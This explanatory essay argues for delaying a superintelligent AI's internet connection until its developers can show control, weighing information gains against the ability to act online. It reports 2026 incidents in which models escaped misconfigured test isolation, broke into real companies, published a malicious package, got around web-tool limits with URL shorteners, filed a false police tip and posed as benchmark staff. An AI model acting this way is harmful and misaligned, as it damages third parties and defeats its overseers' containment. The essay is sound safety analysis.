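# Delaying a superintelligent AI's connection to the internet until control is assured

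## The proposal and the argument behind it

Some writers on AI safety propose that the developers of a superintelligent AI should keep it off the internet until they can show that they control it. Unlike a ban on superintelligence, this would let developers build the system, and the confinement would end once they had shown control. The reasoning is roughly that connecting the system would give it access to much of what people have ever written and, at the same time, the means to act on the world, and that nobody could count on being able to undo the connection.

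A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Researchers do not agree that any existing system qualifies. The limited evidence about how AI systems behave online comes from frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time), so using it to predict how a superintelligence would behave is extrapolation. The most relevant evidence comes from agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a code environment. An agent that looks for a way around an obstacle during a task shows more about what an AI would do with an internet connection than a chatbot that answers one question from memory.

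Isolation, called boxing in older texts, means running an AI system with no network path to the outside world. Control is the developers' ability to direct, correct and stop a system, whatever its aims. Alignment is how closely the system's aims and conduct match what its developers intend. A system with excellent aims that nobody could switch off would be aligned but not under control. Developers could also control a badly aligned system if it ran on a computer they could reliably shut down.

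The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, submitted an online form despite instructions to stop before submission. This was a minor failure of alignment. It was also a failure of control if no one at Anthropic could have stopped the submission. According to The Tribune, Anthropic believes that alignment training alone may not prevent unintended actions, so developers also need restricted access and continuous monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from ChatGPT maker OpenAI, similarly lists monitoring, alignment and containment as separate safeguards.

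The proposal makes control, rather than alignment, the condition for connecting the AI to the internet, presumably because a developer can test a stop mechanism more directly than it can test the system's goals.

### Where the idea came from

Isolation is one of the early ideas in AI safety. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed it as a form of capability control, meaning any method that limits what a system can do. He recommended such methods only as a supplement to giving the system acceptable aims. *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, the Max Planck Society's summary of a study in computability theory, describes much the same two options. Developers could isolate the system from the internet and all other devices, or they could give it goals in humanity's interest from the outset. An isolated system would be significantly less powerful,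 and so less useful to its developers.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on the risks of AI, discussed the danger of connecting AI to the internet on the computer scientist Lex Fridman's podcast. In the clip *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake* (2023), he recalls what many safety researchers had for years called the most dangerous things to do with an AI. One was to teach it to write code, since that is a first step towards recursive self-improvement, in which a system builds better versions of itself. Another was to connect it to the internet and let it visit websites, download things on its own and talk to people, which Tegmark says has already been done.

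He then retells a joke by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superintelligence. People used to mock Yudkowsky for worrying, because they thought it obvious that developers with a really strong AI would keep it in a box and study it, and never connect it to the internet. Then the developers made chatbots. In this story, isolation is the sceptics' reason for not being alarmed.

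Tegmark explains his warning about code but not his warning about the internet, so the argument for the second has to come from elsewhere. He wants a delay rather than a permanent ban. He is confident that people can solve the problem of control, though not at the current pace, and he asks for "a little more time".

### Five things that connection can mean

A developer can let an AI visit websites, download files or talk to people without granting the other two permissions. "Connected to the internet" covers at least five arrangements, and the case for delay is much stronger for some of them than for others.

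The weakest form of connection is training on web text. Developers save pages from the web as files and train a model on them, which requires no network link to the model. A completely isolated system may therefore have learned from a large part of the internet, up to the date the pages were collected. Keeping that material from it would require a separate policy on what goes into the training files, because disconnecting the system does not restrict them. Tegmark describes such a policy in the same conversation. He says the AI researcher Stuart Russell has argued that nobody should teach an AI about human psychology and manipulation, and gives the example that it should not read Daniel Kahneman's book on cognitive biases.

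A model may also search an offline copy of the web, a stored and indexed set of pages, without reaching any outside system. ChatGPT has a setting that, according to Search Engine Roundtable, limits web search to pages OpenAI has already indexed or cached. If a user asks for a particular address, the search can use it only if that page is stored, and the results may not show when OpenAI copied it. An offline copy can still contain false information and malicious instructions, which are text planted to steer a model that reads it. It therefore prevents the model from affecting the outside world much more thoroughly than it protects the model from outside influence. OpenAI has built a larger version for training, which it calls an "offline world". The company's statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents, OpenAI Is Now Training Its* (2026) describes a cached version of the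 web in which models can still learn to browse, search and use applications.

Letting a model read live pages also gives it a way to send out a little data, because a computer reads a page by sending a request to somebody else's server, and the model may have chosen or composed the address in that request. Developers who want to permit only reading therefore have to police the requests route by route. *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment* (Willison, 2026) reports experiments showing that the environment in which ChatGPT runs code was partly connected. Code there could not make general outbound requests, but package managers, the programs that fetch ready-made software, could work through internal proxies with a curated selection, and a separate privileged mechanism could fetch certain public addresses. Models sometimes evade such limits. In some of the incidents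 that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, models used URL-shortening services to get around the restrictions in their web tools.

Most people who fear connection are worried about an AI sending data and running code on outside systems. This includes filling in forms, writing to people, uploading files, renting servers and breaking into them. An AI with permission to read can end up doing these things too. According to The Tribune, Claude Mythos Preview was using a scientific analysis tool on a university's website when the tool returned an error. The model found a vulnerability in a script and used it to run commands on the university's server. It was able to go from reading to acting because of a flaw in a script that neither Anthropic nor the model had written, and a developer cannot inspect every server on the web for similar flaws.

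People tend to forget the last arrangement, in which a model has no browser and no permission to go online but runs on a computer with a network link. This arrangement is common because developers need the link for their own purposes. OpenAI concedes that complete isolation is not currently feasible, since some monitoring and testing processes need outside connections, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

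Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model attacks an invented company inside a private test environment. It found three incidents, over six runs (about one run in 23,500), in which models got into real computer systems. In each incident, the prompt had wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the access to a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment. The post distinguishes these incidents from one at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, where the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access.

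OpenAI had a similar surprise on 20 September 2026, when an agent that was supposed to stay inside the offline world found a misconfigured part of the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses. The agent used it to send questions to an outside chatbot and receive answers, according to *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו* on the Israeli news site ynet.

A faulty network setting doesn't depend on how capable the AI is, so a superintelligence would presumably find at least the gaps that weaker systems have found. But six runs of Claude are not enough to establish how many more gaps it would find, or whether it would try to use them.

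The proposal is to withhold live internet access, meaning the ability to exchange data with real websites and servers. This covers reading live pages, sending data and running code elsewhere. Developers would also have to find and close any unintended connections. The proposal still allows training on web text and searching an offline copy of the web.

### The argument in five premises

The case for delay then runs as follows.

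1. Connection gives the system a large amount of information at once.
2. Connection gives the system the ability to act at a distance.
3. Connection is hard to undo.
4. Developers can establish control better before connection than after it.
5. Waiting costs less than the loss that it avoids.

Therefore, developers should keep the system off the internet until they have established control.

Each premise can be false while the other four are true, and the damage to the conclusion differs from case to case.

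The Max Planck Society page combines premises 1 and 2 in its opening lines, where a connected superintelligence may have access to "all the data of humanity" and could take over every machine online. The argument can rest on much weaker claims, but connection must still add something. If training and an offline copy have already supplied nearly everything of value, premise 1 fails, because the live web would add only what people have written since. The danger in premise 2 would remain, but the case for keeping information from the system would fail. Developers could then give it as large an offline copy as they liked while still withholding the live connection.

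The mechanism behind Premise 2 is simple. Tegmark remarks that an AI in need of more hardware can rent it in the cloud and pay with what it earns from the services it provides. It needs accounts and other people's computers, but no robot. The premise could fail if outside systems resist such activity better than expected. It could also fail because an isolated system can already act at a distance through the people who read its answers. Tegmark raises this worry when he says that skill in manipulation could one day let AIs persuade humans to let them out. Connection would still be dangerous in that case, but isolation would be too, which would somewhat weaken the contrast between them.

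Premise 3 is about effects that outlast the connection. Developers can usually cut a link, but they cannot so easily recall data that has left, repair a system that the AI has altered, or find a copy that it has made of itself on a rented server. If they could do all of these things reliably, they would have little reason to settle the question of control in advance, because they could connect the AI, watch it, and disconnect it at the first sign of trouble. The argument treats connection as a threshold because these effects are hard to undo.

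In the podcast conversation, Fridman raised a view, attributed to OpenAI head Sam Altman, that conflicts with premise 4. On this view, developers should release systems often and openly while these are still fairly weak, learn as much as possible, and halt when they see signs of human-level or superhuman intelligence. The reasoning is that people learn control largely through exposure, and learn little from a system in a box about how it will behave outside one. But as Fridman states it, the view recommends a halt at the stage where the proposal begins to apply, so the two sides could agree about a superintelligence and still disagree about weaker systems. Their disagreement is over whether lessons from connecting those systems carry over to a stronger one. Tegmark worries that much safety research had assumed advanced AI would be understandable to people and perhaps even able to prove itself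 safe, whereas large language models are poorly understood and have gone further than those researchers expected.

Premise 5 is a comparison, and a little notation shows how it leans on the others. Let $p_0$ be the chance of a disastrous loss if developers connect the system now, $p_1$ the chance if they connect it after a period of isolated testing, $L$ the size of the loss and $C$ the cost of waiting. Waiting is worthwhile if

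$$(p_0 - p_1)\,L > C.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that testing would cut the chance of disaster from 3 in 100 to 1 in 100. Then waiting is worth up to 2% of the loss, which is a great deal if the loss is a civilisation. But if the developers learn nothing from isolated testing, $p_0$ and $p_1$ are equal and the left side is zero, however large $L$ is. A more frightening description of the catastrophe therefore cannot win over someone who doubts premise 4. The formula is crude because it ignores the value of merely postponing a disaster and the possibility that a rival connects its own system in the meantime. If a rival does, the first developer's patience may not lower the risk to the world by much.

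Premises 1 and 5 are also in tension. The information that makes connection dangerous also accounts for much of its usefulness, so the more a superintelligence would gain from the live web, the more its developers give up by waiting. Premise 2 raises the same problem, since a system that can do harm remotely can also do paid work remotely. An advocate of delay therefore cannot strengthen the argument just by claiming that a connected system would be more powerful, because $C$ may grow along with $L$.

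Developers gave their models web access before anyone had settled these questions. In October 2026, two of the leading developers announced that they had withdrawn some of that access. OpenAI had removed it from frontier models in training but not from its users, as Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, and ynet reported between them. Anthropic had removed it from its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

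## What access to the internet's information adds

Premise 1 is that connection would give a superintelligence a large amount of information at once. Bostrom makes a well-known argument for it in chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, where he considers how long a machine of roughly human ability would take to become radically superintelligent. He thinks this transition, which he calls the takeoff, is more likely to last somewhere between minutes and years than decades, partly because people have already written down so much for the machine to read.

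### Bostrom's formula and the content overhang

Bostrom treats the speed of improvement as a ratio:

$$\text{Rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{Optimization power}}{\text{Recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the skilled effort that programmers or the system itself put into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. When it is high, a lot of work produces little gain. Bostrom calls the expression "merely qualitative" because he has not specified how to measure any of the three quantities, so nobody can use it to calculate a date. It does distinguish two ways progress could speed up, more effort and less resistance, and the internet's contents mainly affect resistance.

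Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, works out how much depends on recalcitrance. Suppose that a system of intelligence $I$ contributes effort $\alpha I$ to its own improvement, while outside researchers contribute a fixed amount $\beta$. If recalcitrance is a constant $k$, then

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\alpha I + \beta}{k},$$

and intelligence grows exponentially. But recalcitrance might itself rise in step with intelligence, for instance because the system makes the easy discoveries first. The rate of growth then levels off towards a constant, and there is no explosion. The philosopher David Thorstad believes that recalcitrance has in fact been rising. According to *Summary*, an online digest of his paper against the idea of a runaway takeoff, he points to fifty years of better hardware that brought diminishing returns in intelligence. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff therefore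 needs a reason for recalcitrance to be low at the critical time, and existing human writing is one candidate.

Developers can improve a system's algorithms, its hardware or its content. Bostrom uses "content" to mean roughly what the system knows, as opposed to how it thinks. He imagines a remote descendant of TextRunner, a University of Washington program that extracted simple pieces of information from 500 million web pages. The descendant reads about as fast as TextRunner but understands as much as a ten-year-old. It thinks faster and remembers more than any adult but knows much less, so it might solve problems about as well as a person. Within a few weeks, with no change to its algorithms, it would have mastered everything in the Library of Congress and become at least weakly superintelligent.

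The content overhang is the stock of knowledge that people have already written down and that an AI could absorb quickly once it can read well and has access to it. Recalcitrance then drops suddenly because people have already done the slow part of the work, which took centuries. Programmers have to add to the AI's knowledge by slower means until it reads well enough to learn another fact in the time it takes to read a page.

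In an invented example, a system that applies a constant 1 unit of effort against a recalcitrance of 10 gains 0.1 points of ability a week. If a library cuts recalcitrance to 0.1, the system gains 10 points a week. If the library can add 30 points in total, the system gains them in three weeks rather than 300 weeks, or nearly six years. Recalcitrance then goes back up. The overhang produces a one-time jump, which leads to lasting acceleration only if the system's new knowledge makes it better at improving itself.

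### How fast a machine could read the web

The figures in this example are illustrative and do not describe any actual system. Take a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, a token being the unit in which a language model handles text, usually a word or part of one. Let 10,000 copies of a model share the reading, each at 5,000 tokens a second. The time they need is

$$\frac{15 \times 10^{12}}{10{,}000 \times 5{,}000} = 300{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 3.5 \text{ days}.$$

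The corpus holds roughly 11 trillion words, at about three-quarters of a word per token. One person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need more than 80,000 years to read it.

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data* estimates that people have produced about 300 trillion tokens of public text good enough for training, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The corpus in this example is only 5% of the central estimate. The same 10,000 copies could read all 300 trillion tokens in about ten weeks.

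The figure of 3.5 days is closer to a lower limit for these imaginary copies than to a forecast, because learning from the corpus is harder than reading it. Each copy sees only a ten-thousandth of the corpus, so the copies have to pool what they have learned. Bostrom expects digital minds to share memories by swapping data files, but says this requires a standard format for representing memories. The system also needs enough memory to hold what it reads. When today's language models read something in the middle of a task, it goes into a working memory of limited size. They acquire most of their lasting knowledge in training, when developers adjust the model's internal parameters, and that takes more computation per token than reading alone.

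### Models that have already read the web

Bostrom argued that content makes recalcitrance low on the condition that an AI reaches human level without previously having had access to the material or been able to digest it. In the comments on *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, one participant doubted that this condition would hold, asking why a human-level system that reads very fast would not have read most of the internet already while learning to read. Another participant suggested that weaker systems might be unable to read at all, so that the ability arrives suddenly, but conceded that somebody would then have to explain the suddenness.

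The doubter has largely been right about language models. They learned to read by training on text from the web, so their comprehension and knowledge grew together. According to Epoch AI, the most powerful systems are language models trained mainly on trillions of words of human writing from the internet. Developers did not go on to build the machine Bostrom imagined, which reads well but knows little. A superintelligence descended from language models would already have made much of the jump during training, and a live connection could not produce that part again. One built by a method that needed no web text could still have the whole overhang ahead of it.

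The part of the condition about digestion is harder to dismiss, because a model may process a document in training and take little from it. A more intelligent successor might get much more out of the same files, for instance by combining results from two distant fields to solve a problem in a third. Nobody knows how much is left to extract. But the successor could do this from stored files in complete isolation, so the untapped information is a reason to watch an isolated superintelligence closely, not a particular reason to fear connecting it.

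Tests of models with and without web search roughly show what access still adds after training. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave five commercial models 400 multiple-choice questions. Half were on common knowledge, and the models got at least 98.5% of these right without searching. The other half were on news from 17 and 18 November 2025, which, as far as the authors knew, came after the models' training data ended. Search made a large difference on the news questions for GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast, the two models that used it most sensibly.

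*Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) covers looking up entries in the list of dangerous goods that shippers must follow. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) includes a small experiment in which two models answered French trivia questions with and without a search engine. Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the tests, has 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge. The figures for Claude Mythos Preview come from *Humanity’s Last Exam*, an online copy of Anthropic's results.

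| Test | Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| News from after training | GPT-5 mini | 37% | 83% |
| News from after training | Grok 4 Fast | 24% | 83% |
| Dangerous-goods lookup | GPT-5.4 Mini | 32.2% | 81.9% |
| French trivia | Qwen3.5-9B | 47% | 79% |
| French trivia | Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 63% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% (search and other tools) |

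The news scores without search are low partly because the models were allowed to answer "not enough information" and often did so rather than guess, which counted as wrong.

The largest gain in the table, almost 50 points for GPT-5.4 Mini, was on a task whose answers are in a published list. Search brought this small model close to the scores that large commercial models reach without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained only 5.6 points on the same task, at 538 times the cost. Claude Mythos Preview, by far the strongest model in the table, gained 7.9 points on the exam, and some of that may have come from its ability to run code. Its context was limited to 3 million tokens, a five-millionth of the corpus in the reading example, so it was looking things up rather than absorbing the web.

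Scores with search can also include answers that a model copied from the web. For the Mythos test, Anthropic blocked known websites that discuss the exam and had another model check the transcripts for copied answers. Missed cases seem to have little effect on the score. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) lowered the model's score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better check caught three more cases.

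These results are hard to extrapolate to a superintelligence. Stronger models tend to remember more from training, which leaves less for search to add, but they may also be better at searching. In the trivia experiment, Qwen3.5-9B gained 32 points and Llama-3.1-8B gained 12 from the same search tool, and the paper suggests that skill at writing queries explains the difference. A superintelligence would presumably know more than any current model and also search better, and it is unclear from these tests which would matter more. Search also does not always help. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports lower overall accuracy with search on SafetyBench and BBQ, which test judgement about safety and social bias more than memory for facts.

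### Learning from text and learning from trial

Text may also be the wrong material to learn from, because the web mostly records what people did and saw, and an agent might learn more from the results of its own actions. One commenter in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion used teaching as an example, saying that people who have read the theory still learn most from practice, including its setbacks.

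Benthall treats intelligence partly as skill at prediction, and lists four ways a system could predict better: calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions, or obtaining better data. Calculations can't be more than perfectly accurate, and hardware limits their speed. A system also has no intelligent way to improve its starting assumptions, since these are whatever it believed before it saw any evidence. Only data has no known limit, and to get more of it, a system has to interact with the thing it is predicting rather than just think.

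Benthall meant this as an argument against an intelligence explosion, and he concluded that people should worry instead about policy on data access. But advocates of delay can also use the argument. If an isolated system soon runs out of ways to improve itself, it most lacks contact with the world, and withholding that contact would slow it down.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) raises a related problem for predictions of a fast takeoff. If the remaining problems are easy, even an agent that acts at random soon finds something that works, and in the paper's easy scenario superior intelligence speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.8. If the problems are hard, the agent has to test uncertain hypotheses, and physical tests take time. Reading can help it choose which experiments to run, but it cannot speed up physical processes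 such as cell growth.

A recent engineering benchmark shows how far agents get with reading and limited practice. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 frontier models 26 tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an electric aircraft, with 4 to 18 hours for each. The agents could search and read a stored copy of the web from 1 October 2026 but had no other internet access. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, got on average 54.6% of the way from the starting design to the estimated ceiling. Existing work was of limited help, since none of the closest public tools that the researchers could run scored above 0.259 on a scale where the ceiling was 1.

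The models also scored an average of 18 points lower on hidden cases than on practice cases, and they overestimated their hidden scores by 21 points. In the aircraft task, they could read about aircraft and fly a few practice flights, but they could not run the simulator that graded them. Only one attempt in 112 reached the ceiling. Cole and colleagues chose tasks that frontier models found hard, so the low scores do not represent engineering work in general. Still, more reading would probably not have closed the gap between practice and hidden cases, because the models lacked results from the conditions that determined their score.

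The AI systems would not have needed the internet to get those results, however, because the researchers could have let them run the simulator inside the test environment. An isolated system can learn a great deal by running code, checking proofs and using simulations. But it cannot get feedback from real people, markets and servers without acting on them.

### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that machines may eventually be better than people at nearly every mental task, but he disputes that a single project could start with a tiny share of the world's resources and overtake everyone else within weeks. He had already debated this at length with Yudkowsky, and *Superintelligence 6* lists their exchange among the main criticisms of a fast takeoff. In Hanson's view, "intelligence" means being good at many mental tasks, each of which draws on many separate skills or pieces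 of software, so a project could not improve them all in a single place. To overtake everyone else, it would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, which is already trying to innovate as fast as it can. Better software may well help a project write better software, but it helps the project's rivals in the same way.

The objection is a particular problem for the content overhang, because rivals can read the public web too. A project could gain a lead only by reading it earlier or understanding it better, and developers have been competing to read it for years. In April 2024, Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast* reported Epoch's estimate that training data was growing by 200% a year while the data on the internet grew by about 7%. *The AI revolution is running out of data. What can researchers do?* (Jones, 2024) described developers as "rapidly picking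 the Internet clean".

Private data could still give one project an advantage. Jones reports a sharp increase in data providers that block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. A system that got past those barriers would have information that its rivals lacked. That information might be very valuable in a particular industry, but it seems unlikely to supply the thousands of separate improvements that Hanson thinks a runaway project needs.

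More importantly, the case for delay holds even without a runaway project, because a connected system could do serious and permanent damage while still far less capable than the rest of the world combined. Hanson's objection is a reason to expect a smaller loss ($L$ in the earlier inequality), but it does not settle whether connecting the system would be safe.

### What a live connection still adds

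Internet access most clearly adds fresh facts, as the news questions showed. If the 7% growth rate applies to Epoch AI's figure of 300 trillion tokens, people add about 21 trillion tokens of public text a year, more than the corpus in the reading example. This estimate is rough because the growth rate is for all data on the internet. But developers can supply most of this new text by refreshing an offline copy of the web, like the one OpenAI built for training. The system would then lack only what had changed since the last refresh, and a month's delay would hardly matter for most scientific questions.

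Developers can buy archives of unpublished or paid material and load them into an isolated system, just as they can with public text. A live connection adds access to material that nobody has agreed to hand over, but the system would have to open accounts, persuade people or break in to get it.

Internet access also reveals details of systems in current use, such as which version of a program a server runs or which password still works. These go out of date quickly, and many never appear in any corpus. Claude Mythos Preview presumably learned of the flaw in the university's script while using the university's website, since it would have had little chance to read about it beforehand. Such details are very useful to an AI that can act on them, but have little use otherwise.

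Information seems to account for only a small share of the step for a system that has trained on the web and can search a recent offline copy, though nobody can put a defensible percentage on it. The gain of 7.9 points for Claude Mythos Preview fits this, but an exam with known answers cannot test what a superintelligence would do with facts that nobody has yet put together. The strong form of premise 1, that connection delivers most of human knowledge at once, holds only for a system whose developers had kept it away from text until then. For any other system, most of the step has to come from the ability to act, which the system would also need to get much of the information that an offline copy leaves out.

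## What the ability to act online adds

An isolated system can affect the world only through its output. Somebody has to read its answer, run its program or carry its file to another machine, and that person can refuse. A live connection removes the need for that person. Premise 2 is that the system could then act at a distance, which it might do through at least five channels: other people's computers, money, other people, further copies of itself, and what others read.

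### Five channels of action

An isolated system can use only the computers its developers gave it. Once connected, it can contact any machine on the internet that accepts requests, and some of those machines have poor security. Attempts to break in take so few resources that the system can keep trying even if nearly all of them fail. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which an internal research model, unable to reach its intended target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.

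Good defences make this channel much less useful. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) reports that a human attacker used an AI agent against three companies. The agent was doing what its operator wanted, so this was misuse rather than a loss of control. At its peak it sent Perplexity, an AI search company, about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, and by Perplexity's account every attempt failed. At another company it took over a customer's workspace, and at the third it installed a program that collected stored passwords.

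An isolated system can advise its developers on how to earn money, but it cannot hold or spend any. A connected one might sell its work, open accounts and pay for the rented hardware that Tegmark worries about. There is little evidence that current models can do this. During one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to pay for a phone number by trying credentials for online payment services and looking for cryptocurrency, but it got no money, according to Anthropic. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes a separate case in which the same model took data from a state agency's website without paying the usual fee. Avoiding a fee falls far short of raising capital. Banks also check their customers' identities, although a superintelligence might find a person to open an account for it.

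Before it is connected, the system can try to persuade only its developers and testers, who are few and know they are dealing with an AI. Afterwards it can write to any number of strangers under any name, and if it has money it can hire them. In October 2026, the research company Trajectory Labs asked roughly 40 agents for the official answers to problems that did not exist in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and repeatedly told them never to give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that some posed as Epoch staff. In three hours the agents sent 487 messages through a channel Epoch had opened for them. Trajectory Labs says they ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

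Developers can run many copies of an isolated system, but they decide how many and can switch them all off. A connected system might put copies on rented or stolen machines outside its developers' control. This would be difficult because a frontier model's files are very large and need specialised hardware, and Claude never tried to copy itself out in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. But a system can also work on many tasks at once without moving its files. In the operation against Perplexity, one worker agent created 276 follow-up tasks in 19.5 hours and ran up to 14 of them at once.

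Finally, a connected system can change what the public reads without relying on somebody to publish its output, as an isolated system must, and it can publish faster than people can check. Townsend (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website*, reports that OpenAI's agents made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits to a small German wiki over three months, or at least 160 a day, and resisted the moderator's attempts to remove them. An edit that survives long enough could also reach other AI systems by ending up in a later model's training data.

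### Why the channels could add up to a step

Mythos 5 searched for money as part of a longer plan that used several channels. The model's task was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must break into an invented target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Publishing there required an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number, which cost money.

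When Mythos 5 could not get the money, it found a free email service and went ahead. Fifteen real systems installed the package. One belonged to a security company the model had not known about, and it used the company's leaked credentials to enter the company's database.

If paying for a phone number had been the only way forward, the plan would have failed. The number of alternatives matters a great deal in plans like this. Suppose that a plan has to get past $m$ obstacles, that there are $r$ independent routes past each one, and that any single route works with probability $q$. The chance that the whole plan works is

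$$P = \left(1 - (1-q)^r\right)^m.$$

In a hypothetical plan, an AI must get past four obstacles, and each route past an obstacle works 30% of the time. While the AI is isolated, its only route past each obstacle is through the people who operate the system, so $r = 1$ and the plan works 0.8% of the time. If connecting the AI to the internet opens four more routes past each obstacle at once, the chance rises to 48%. If developers open them one at a time, it rises to 7%, then 19%, then 33% and finally 48%. The final risk is the same, but the developers have three earlier points at which they could notice trouble and stop.

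Under this formula, the plan's chance of success also depends heavily on the system's skill. If each route works only 5% of the time, the plan succeeds about once in 380 attempts, even with all five routes open. Raising that rate sixfold, to 30%, makes the plan more than 180 times as likely to succeed. A plan that current models almost never complete could therefore be fairly easy for a much more capable one.

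Several things could make the change gradual instead. The routes may not be independent, because one defence, such as a monitor that cuts the connection at the first unauthorised act, can close many of them. The plan also fails if even one obstacle has no way round it, however many routes lead past the others. Some routes are also slow. A new account usually has a low spending limit, and a false identity may need months of activity before people trust it. If an isolated system already had a lot of influence over its operators, connecting it would add less.

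### What happened in 2026

In the 2026 incidents, models reached the internet because isolation failed, because someone had misconfigured it, or, in the UK test, because the testers had allowed access. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler suggests treating the OpenAI, Anthropic and UK cases as distinct failures with different remedies, while others have seen them as a series of increasing severity.

During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Willison (2026) believes they were looking for the answers to the test. All four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July and September came from one outside partner's misconfigured tests.

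The evidence about Australia is weaker. *Rogue AI Agents Hacked a Government Website (2026)*, by Aleinikov, describes agents that got around limits on their web access and hacked three sites, including an Australian government service. The source is a cloud engineer's personal blog, though it cites confirmation from OpenAI and Australia's prime minister.

| Incident | Setting | Outcome | Known harm |
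|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, July | Cybersecurity test; isolation failed | Models entered the company's production systems | Unauthorised access |
| Claude Opus 4.7, disclosed 30 July | Cybersecurity test; misconfigured isolation | Four runs attacked a real company with the same name as the invented target | Model took credentials, reached several hundred rows of production data and deleted records |
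| Claude Mythos 5, disclosed 30 July | Cybersecurity test; misconfigured isolation | Malicious package ran on 15 real systems | Access to a security company's database |
| Anthropic's internal research model, disclosed 30 July | Cybersecurity test; misconfigured isolation | Model broke into one company's application, then stopped | Unauthorised access |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, disclosed 9 September | Cybersecurity test; misconfigured isolation | Model broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Unauthorised access; no worse than the July cases, on Anthropic's preliminary view |
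| Several Claude models, disclosed 9 October | Mostly evaluations with web access | Models ran commands on a university server, sent real forms and took data without paying | Minimal, according to Anthropic |
| Agents and an Australian government service, reported in September | Limits on web access failed | Agents hacked three sites | Unauthorised access |

The Claude models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that it was attacking a real company but carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. The internal research model stopped when it realised that it had accessed an account unrelated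 to the task. But when researchers reran it from earlier points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped by chance.

In July, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the prompt had wrongly told the models that they were offline. By September it had revised that view, after researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident without the preceding context. Those copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the environment was not a simulation, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

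Anthropic now blames the incidents on two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, in which it keeps trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm. A better network setting would have prevented the incidents but not corrected either tendency.

The cases from October were less serious but arose from more ordinary work. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form because its practice copy had failed to load or it had closed the copy by accident. Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing example tasks on random web pages when it came to a police page about an unsolved homicide. It filled in the tip form as an invented witness, claiming to "recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" (Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*). Southern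 points out that the page had not described a suspect. The Philadelphia police say the tip went to spam and no further. Anthropic thinks Haiku was producing sample content rather than trying to deceive anyone, but a detective who read the tip could not have known that.

OpenAI's agents had also interfered with US government websites. Engadget names the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* reports that the agents obtained data.

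Replacing a website with a copy doesn't help much if the agents can still reach the original. When researchers moved the FrontierMath experiment to a local copy of Epoch's site, some agents recognised the substitution and went back to the real one.

### The UK test and Anthropic's transcript search

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the most useful figures, because it deliberately gave its agents internet access and counted all the runs. In July 2026 it tested seven models on two simulated networks. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure what the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs, or 8.2%.

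Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 21% of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, or 3% of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

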